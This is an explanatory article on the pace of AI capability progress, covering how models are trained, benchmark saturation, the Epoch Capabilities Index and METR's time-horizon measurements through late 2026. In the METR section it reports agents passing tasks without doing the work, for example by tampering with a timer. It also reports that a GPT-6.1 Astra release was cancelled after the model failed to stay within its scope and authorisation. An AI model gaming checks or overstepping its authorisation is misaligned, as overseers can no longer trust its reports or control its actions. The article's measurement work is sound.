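# The pace of AI capability progress and the limits of deployed systems

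## What is being measured and how models are built

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the best general-purpose AI models gain abilities. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug a program and read a chart, whereas most earlier AI software did one job. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and in late 2026 the leading public ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers track these models through test scores, the length of the jobs they can finish, new scientific results and records from workplaces. These measures often seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things.

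Three claims need testing. The first is that AI capabilities have improved steeply for years without a long pause. The second is that deployed systems, meaning models together with the software, tools and safeguards through which people use them, still fail in ways that limit their use. The third is that a frontier model takes so much computing power ("compute") that few organisations can build one.

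None of these claims implies the others, but people cite evidence for one as though it settled another. They treat a solved mathematics problem as proof that office work will soon be automated, or a chatbot's blunder as proof that progress has stopped. Different evidence would count against each claim. A year in which new models did no better than their predecessors on fresh tests would count against the claim of steep gains. Work logs showing that AI finished nearly every ordinary job would count against the claim about limits, and a small laboratory matching the leaders on a modest budget would count against the claim about resources.

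### Training

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training in detail.

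In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text, images and audio, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and train the network to predict what comes next. Given the words "the capital of France is", the network outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the fragment that actually followed more probable. Over trillions of examples, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to follow an argument, because all of these help it predict. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given a question, a base model may well produce five more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

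Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from people who compare answers or, for some tasks, from an automatic check. A computer can run a program against tests or compare a number with the known solution, and it can score millions of attempts without human graders.

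Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, consist of tasks that a computer can mark, because these are easy to score. Training also favours such tasks, so a high score may overstate a model's ability at work that no computer can mark, such as judging whether a business plan is sound.

Frontier models are still built with this recipe. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributed the model of that name to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Developers can also build a good model more cheaply through distillation, in which they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation spreads abilities quickly, but it needs a stronger model to start from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

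### Use

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Early chatbots began answering immediately, but reasoning models first generate a long stretch of intermediate text, called the chain of thought, in which they break a problem into steps, try an approach, and drop it if it fails. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the first reasoning model, o1, reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning during training and with more computation spent on each answer. A longer chain of thought doesn't always help, since some repeat the same steps without making progress. Because the same weights can now produce quite different scores at different effort settings, a score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

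An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it the goal and the current state, for example a screenshot or an error message. The model outputs an action, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the budget runs out. InfoQ (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software this way. Agents can also direct other agents. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's leading public model ran loosely defined engineering work for days in company tests and at times coordinated a thousand or more subagents.

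### Capability, reliability, products and effects

People debating AI progress often don't distinguish between what a model can do at its best, what it does reliably, what a product does, and what changes in the world as a result.

Capability is what a model can do when it has suitable tools, instructions and compute. Measured capability can vary widely with how generously a test provides these. OpenAI tested o1 on a 15-question competition exam for strong American high-school students. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. Developers tend to publish scores obtained under generous conditions. For example, the scores on Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 show each model at its highest available effort unless marked otherwise.

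Reliability is how often a model succeeds when it gets only one try. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, these chances are 99.999% and 59% over five attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails on a problem often fails on it again in the same way. This narrows the gap between the two numbers, but the gap usually remains wide.

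Which number matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof and can discard the rest, but a clinic that answers patients' questions has no such checker, so wrong answers reach patients. Longer tasks also leave more room for error. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, completes the whole task 37% of the time. An agent's ability to notice and undo errors therefore matters a good deal, perhaps as much as its skill at any single step.

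A product is a further step away from the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. When GPT-5 arrived, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a quick answer and deeper reasoning, according to 9to5Mac, so two users could get quite different amounts of computation. Safeguards also make products differ from their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. In most applications of the later Fable 5.2, a question that triggers the biology safeguard goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 5. A poor answer to such a question is evidence about the product but shows little about what Fable 5.2 can do. Good tools can also make a product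 better than the model alone.

The effects of AI models also depend on people. A model that drafts a report in one minute saves little time if an expert then needs an hour to check it, and it saves none at a firm that never adopts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict usefulness or risk in practice. It also describes capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at difficult tasks and fail at some basic ones. A person who can pass a graduate physics exam can almost certainly count the items in a list, and employers routinely rely on such inferences. These inferences are unsafe with AI models, so performance on one task is weaker evidence of performance on another.

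### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, d, is the number of months it takes to double. A quantity that starts at Q stands at Q × 2^(t/d) after t months, because t/d counts the doublings. Setting t to 12 gives the growth over a year:

yearly factor = 2^(12/d)

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
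|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.71 | about 3.3 times | about 11 times |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | about 10 times | about 102 times |

The doubling time in months can also be calculated from the yearly growth factor: d = 12 / log₂(yearly factor). *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, gives growth rates in both forms. According to the dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a doubling time of 5.2 months, which matches 12 / log₂(5).

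To estimate a doubling time, researchers take the base-2 logarithm of each measurement, plot it against the model's release date and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time, d, is one divided by the slope. With only a handful of models released over a short period, the slope is quite uncertain, and projecting the line forward magnifies any error. Over two years, a doubling time of 4 months gives growth of 64 times, while 3.6 months gives about 102 times.

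Some measures have no useful doubling time. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so a benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, however fast they improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, rises by points rather than multiples. Doubling times are better suited to time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A doubled horizon means that the model can complete tasks twice as long, but not necessarily that it is twice as useful.

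### From GPT-2 to late 2026

| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Fluent continuations of almost any passage, often with little sense in them |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | New tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A free conversational product for the general public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | A much stronger general model |
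| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini (OpenAI) | Long reasoning before an answer |
| During 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic), ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Widely available agents for software and web tasks |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Automatic choice between quick answers and reasoning |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | A new leader on Epoch AI's combined index |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Public access to a class of model that Anthropic had at first restricted |
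| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A new generation, with a focus on operating computers |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | The leading public models at the start of December |

The field has become crowded. Epoch AI's dated list of releases from 2023 onwards includes well over a hundred models that the table leaves out. The three November releases fell within ten days of one another. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported Anthropic's on 9 November, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reported OpenAI's on 17 November, and *KI-Wirrwarr: GPT-6, Opus 5.5 & Co.* (Schock, 2026) dates Google's to 18 November.

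Up to GPT-4, models improved mostly because developers made them larger and trained them on more data. From about the time of o1, a growing share of the improvement came from post-training and from extra computation when the models were run.

### Unreleased models

Laboratories also hold models that the public cannot use, some of which are on their way to release. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests and then gave it first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic first limited its Mythos class of models to a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguard sufficient, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Other models are never released in their original form. OpenAI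 called off the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Riley wrote, after internal tests found that the model did not stay within its scope and authorisation well enough.

Results from unreleased models should be considered separately from results for released ones. When an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the result was good evidence that such a model could exist, but not of what a ChatGPT subscriber could get that week. Outsiders usually cannot rerun the test, and the company decides which successes and failures to publish. The secrecy matters less when a result is easy to verify, as a complete proof is, but outsiders still can't tell how many attempts failed.

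Unreleased models also make progress harder to date. A chart that plots scores by release date shows each ability later than the laboratory first had it. If companies lengthen their safety testing, the public curve flattens for a while even when research has not slowed, and a burst of delayed releases can make research appear to have sped up.

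## Benchmark scores combined into one index

A single benchmark can track AI progress for only a short time, usually one to three years before it saturates, according to Epoch AI. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice questions for an American high-school mathematics competition. A slightly better model might have scored 94% and 2%, so neither test would have shown much of the difference. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining many tests, easy and hard, into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

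### How a benchmark wears out

Scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 1% for GPT-4 to 91% for GPT-5 in August 2025, less than two and a half years later. In between, o1-preview scored 31% in September 2024 and o1 scored 73% that December. Only nine percentage points remain above GPT-5's score, so the test can barely distinguish between the models of late 2026.

Scores on programming tests have also risen close to the maximum. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog that relies on developers' own figures, lists successive Claude models rising from 33.4% to 93.9% by June 2026. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, first appeared in May 2025. By 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, had recorded 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on version 2.1. Models still have room to improve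 on some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. Artificial Analysis put the leading model at 53% on that test in June 2026.

Better design can't remove the tradeoff between a benchmark's range and its precision. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models well only near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range of models, but few questions suit any one level, so the results are noisy.

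Leaked questions are harder to spot than saturation, which shows up in the scores. Pretraining text may include a published test and its answers. A model can then recall answers it couldn't have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. Filters catch exact copies more easily than paraphrases or translations. Some test makers therefore keep their questions private or keep replacing them.

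Faulty questions have the opposite effect, at least at first. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 6 of a test's 100 questions. A perfect solver scores 94%, and a model that scores 98% has probably memorised some of the wrong answers.

Developers can also tune a model to the tests that customers look at, or publish only the flattering results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. They counted a benchmark as a likely target if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. They then estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine likely targets and once from ten other benchmarks, all created in 2024 or later. The estimates from the likely targets were slightly higher, by the equivalent of two or three months of normal progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps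 nearly as large. This is evidence against gross inflation, but with so few benchmarks it can't rule out a modest amount. A developer can also tune a model to a test without reporting the score.

Safeguards have recently added another complication. Through Anthropic's programming interface, questions that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards got a refusal. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, testers could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards affected 9% of the tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, so this choice could shift the score by several points without any change in Fable 5's abilities.

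### How the index links different tests

Two pupils' marks from different exams don't show which pupil is abler, because one exam may have been harder. Psychologists dealt with this through item response theory, which, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. Ho and colleagues applied much the same idea to AI models. They give each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. An S-shaped logistic curve then gives the expected score:

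expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A steep slope means that the questions are about equally hard, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level, while a shallow slope means that difficulty varies and scores rise slowly.

The formula can compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example, an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a middle model took both. Both slopes are 1, and the easy test's difficulty is 0.

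1. The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0.
2. The middle model scores 88% on the easy test. The formula gives 88% when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, so the middle model's ability is 2.
3. The middle model scores 27% on the hard test. The formula gives 27% when ability falls short of difficulty by 1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3.
4. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 above that difficulty, at 4.

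The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one. The formula also predicts the unmeasured scores, about 98% for the new model on the easy test and 5% for the old model on the hard test. A model with an ability of 5 would score only one percentage point higher than the new model on the easy test but 15 points higher on the hard one.

The estimates also depend on the slopes. If the hard test's slope were 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2.5 and the new model's ability at 3. A single score isn't enough to determine a slope, so the method needs several models whose abilities are already known from other tests.

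Real scores never agree this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible pairings. They started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusted all these numbers together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out any model with three or fewer scores, because such a model does little to link the benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any rise over time comes from the scores.

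The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. For the published index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google DeepMind paid for the method paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI holds all rights to the index. Anthropic and OpenAI each run their own version.

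On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on a single overall index accounted for about 81% of the variation between models. The errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Google's models did better than predicted. Frontier models also show uneven strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, so the overall ranking was a poor guide to choosing between them for programming.

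The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead of its individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. However, when they dropped benchmarks at random across 100 trials, the estimated rate of progress mostly stayed within about 20% of the original figure.

### The trend so far

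| Model that set a record | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The table omits some smaller records. The scores up to June 2026 come from a dataset that Epoch AI froze on 1 September, and the last two come from an updated version of the index. Each score is an estimate. The 90% range for Fable 5 is roughly 159 to 166, so a lead of one or two points means little.

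The index had one real lull, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, when the record score rose by about a third of a point. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, no gap between records has lasted more than about four months.

Epoch AI measured the change of pace using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit was two straight lines that met on 8 April 2024, with the record rising by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain.

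A later analysis by Epoch AI starts at GPT-4 and sorts models by type instead of date. It found that scores rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. In both analyses, the pace roughly doubled at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and long chains of thought.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above even the faster trend. The line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, predicts about 168 on the model's release date, 9 November, with a 90% prediction range of roughly 164 to 174. The model's score is at the very top of that range, and the line reaches 174 only in about April 2027. GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 was also above the line, but well within its prediction range.

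Two high scores in a row could be the start of another acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Fable 5.2's result notable but "just one data point". They also announced a switch to a Bayesian method of scoring, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, so the forecast and the result are on slightly different scales. When Ho and colleagues ran their acceleration detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

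### Whether progress has accelerated

The ECI might have sped up because of some quirk in how it combines tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared it with other measures of progress. The study used four in all:

- the ECI itself;
- the logarithm of the time horizons measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models;
- a mathematics index, built from the individual questions of several mathematics tests;
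- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves. The simplest was one straight line, meaning steady progress. Another had separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed the line to bend wherever that best fit the data. The other five curved upwards: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

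A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the early models, measured its error on the models from the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process.

Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Across these, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But on any single measure, some of the upward curves forecast about as well, so the study establishes that progress became faster but not what kind of growth it follows. The kind of growth matters a great deal for long-range forecasts, because a steeper straight line and a hyperbola soon diverge.

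Two of the three positive results, the mathematics index and the ECI, also share several tests, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, so they would tend to speed up together. METR's horizons come from a separate set of tasks, so they provide more independent confirmation.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. Developers have not focused recent training on these conditions, so progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task they train for. Another possible explanation is that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

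The study offers almost no evidence about fields other than programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in those two fields, and laboratories have deliberately worked on both. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check. The study therefore doesn't show that the pace of progress has doubled in legal advice, teaching or management.

### What an index point means

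A score of 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. It isn't a percentage of human ability, and a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gaps are easiest to understand through test results. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, and GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME while GPT-5 scored 91%. GPT-5 still scored only 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard problems.

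A high index score also doesn't mean that a model can finish real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Sceptics can object that a straight line on an arbitrary scale cannot show exponential growth. They are right, and a little algebra proves it. Write A for e^C and B for e^D. The formula for the expected score becomes:

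expected score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

Both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. But if C rises by a fixed amount each year, A grows by a fixed factor each year. One researcher could plot C and report linear progress while another plotted A and reported exponential progress, and no benchmark result could show which was right.

A claim of exponential growth requires a quantity with a natural unit, such as hours. Ho and colleagues found a linear relationship between a model's ability and the logarithm of its time horizon, which accounts for 85% of the variation. When the index launched, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points. At 14 points a year, that implies the horizon doubles about every four months. The case for exponential growth therefore depends on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, and on the relationship still holding for models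 far stronger than those used to estimate it.

This objection applies less to the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled at a single moment, any smooth stretching of the scale would multiply the slopes just before and just after that moment by the same factor, so the later slope would still be twice the earlier one. The objection applies more to a gradual upward curve, which the right stretching would turn into a straight line.

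With only 17 record-setting models, a sharp bend and a gradual curve are hard to tell apart. The benchmark scores also don't determine how the scale should be spaced, because Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well. METR's horizons are again the better check because they are measured in hours. Epoch AI found that the horizons' growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which was a smaller change than the one in the index and came about six months after it.

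## The length of tasks that models can complete

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

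METR's chart of horizons against release dates has been unusually influential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, and that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Unlike the number of transistors on a chip, a horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks, the people who did them and the curve that METR fits to the results.

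### From tasks to a curve

METR draws its tasks from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. The third collection has 66 short software tasks. Every task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. A task must be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

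METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. People typically attempt each task about four times, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 set, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

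For each new model, testers use a small practice set to choose the scaffolding. They then run the agent six times on every task in the main set, limiting its time and how much text it can generate. In some runs, the agent gets a passing score without doing the work. An agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer instead. METR searches for such runs with keyword filters, language models and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before the scores become final.

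The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the Epoch index uses, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the human time for a task and β is the slope, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Similarly, the 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. As with the Epoch index, the fit does not use release dates. METR uses them only afterwards, to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale and draw the trend line.

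### GPT-5 as an example

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in METR's original test, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). These two numbers determine the whole logistic curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^β must equal 4, which gives a slope β of ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.81.

For an eight-hour task, t/h is 480/137, or 3.5. Raising 3.5 to the power 0.81 gives about 2.8, and 1 / (1 + 2.8) is about 26%.

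| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%, so GPT-5 failed a fair number of short tasks and completed some that were much longer than its horizon. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a reliable estimate would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

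A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning GPT-5 would therefore have helped with only about a third of these tasks.

### What the hours refer to

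A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, so GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes does not mean that it worked for 137 minutes at a stretch. Agents that succeed at a task usually finish several times faster than a person, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. Running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, because a person may be able to do the same job in a few hours.

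METR measures a task's length by timing people who have never seen the task before, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on the same software for years might need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon is a lower bar than a day of an experienced employee's work.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a whole job, or any fixed share of one. Most jobs involve other people and produce results that no program can score. Bloom and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Naam (2026)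 argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart far exceed the horizons that OpenAI and Google record on their own staff's work.

### A trend that outgrew its tasks

In March 2025, Bloom and colleagues found that the length of the longest tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August the pace looked faster, and ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

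*Time Horizon 1.1* describes METR's January 2026 revision of its task set, which grew from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
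| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original estimates for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Recent growth is faster in the last column because the horizon estimates were revised, not because the models changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most of the revised horizons lay within the original margins of error, but those margins were wide. If GPT-5's slope stayed at 0.81, the revision alone would raise its predicted success on an eight-hour task from 26% to 34%.

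The scale was least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour.

A set of tasks also needs some that the model mostly fails, because the fitted curve has to fall below 50% at some task length. By February 2026, hardly any such tasks were left. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

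Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made a forecast in early 2026 that Cotra soon decided was too low. On 14 January the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster growth and forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half of the central forecast within weeks. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed instead that horizons on METR's kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by December.

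It was hard to choose which past growth rate to project. A five-hour time horizon grows in a year to about 18 hours if it doubles every 196 days, 34 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 86 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Cotra's forecast stayed close to the slowest of these rates, and METR published the two faster ones two weeks later, on 29 January. Others have erred in the opposite direction. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August of that year. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month.

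### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports how public models performed on a new set of tasks testing abilities that matter for AI research. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. On the new tasks with checkable answers, horizons reached up to 27 hours and doubled about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

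Older measurements broadly agree with this pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when Anthropic released it in February 2025. Going from one hour to 27 takes nearly five doublings, or about one every four months. The match is only rough, because the two horizons were measured on different tasks. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, rather less than the full working week that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported.

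The result makes Cotra's forecasts hard to score. A horizon of 27 hours is close to the 24-hour forecast that Cotra abandoned in March and far below the later guess of 100 hours. But Cotra was forecasting horizons on METR's older software tasks, and the new tasks are harder. On the old tasks, any measurement near either forecast would have been too unreliable to show which was closer. The first forecast may have been nearly right or badly wrong, depending on how the two sets of tasks compare.

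METR also tested models on two kinds of work that require judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 still earned a grade of "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than METR's standard for adopting an evaluation. In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

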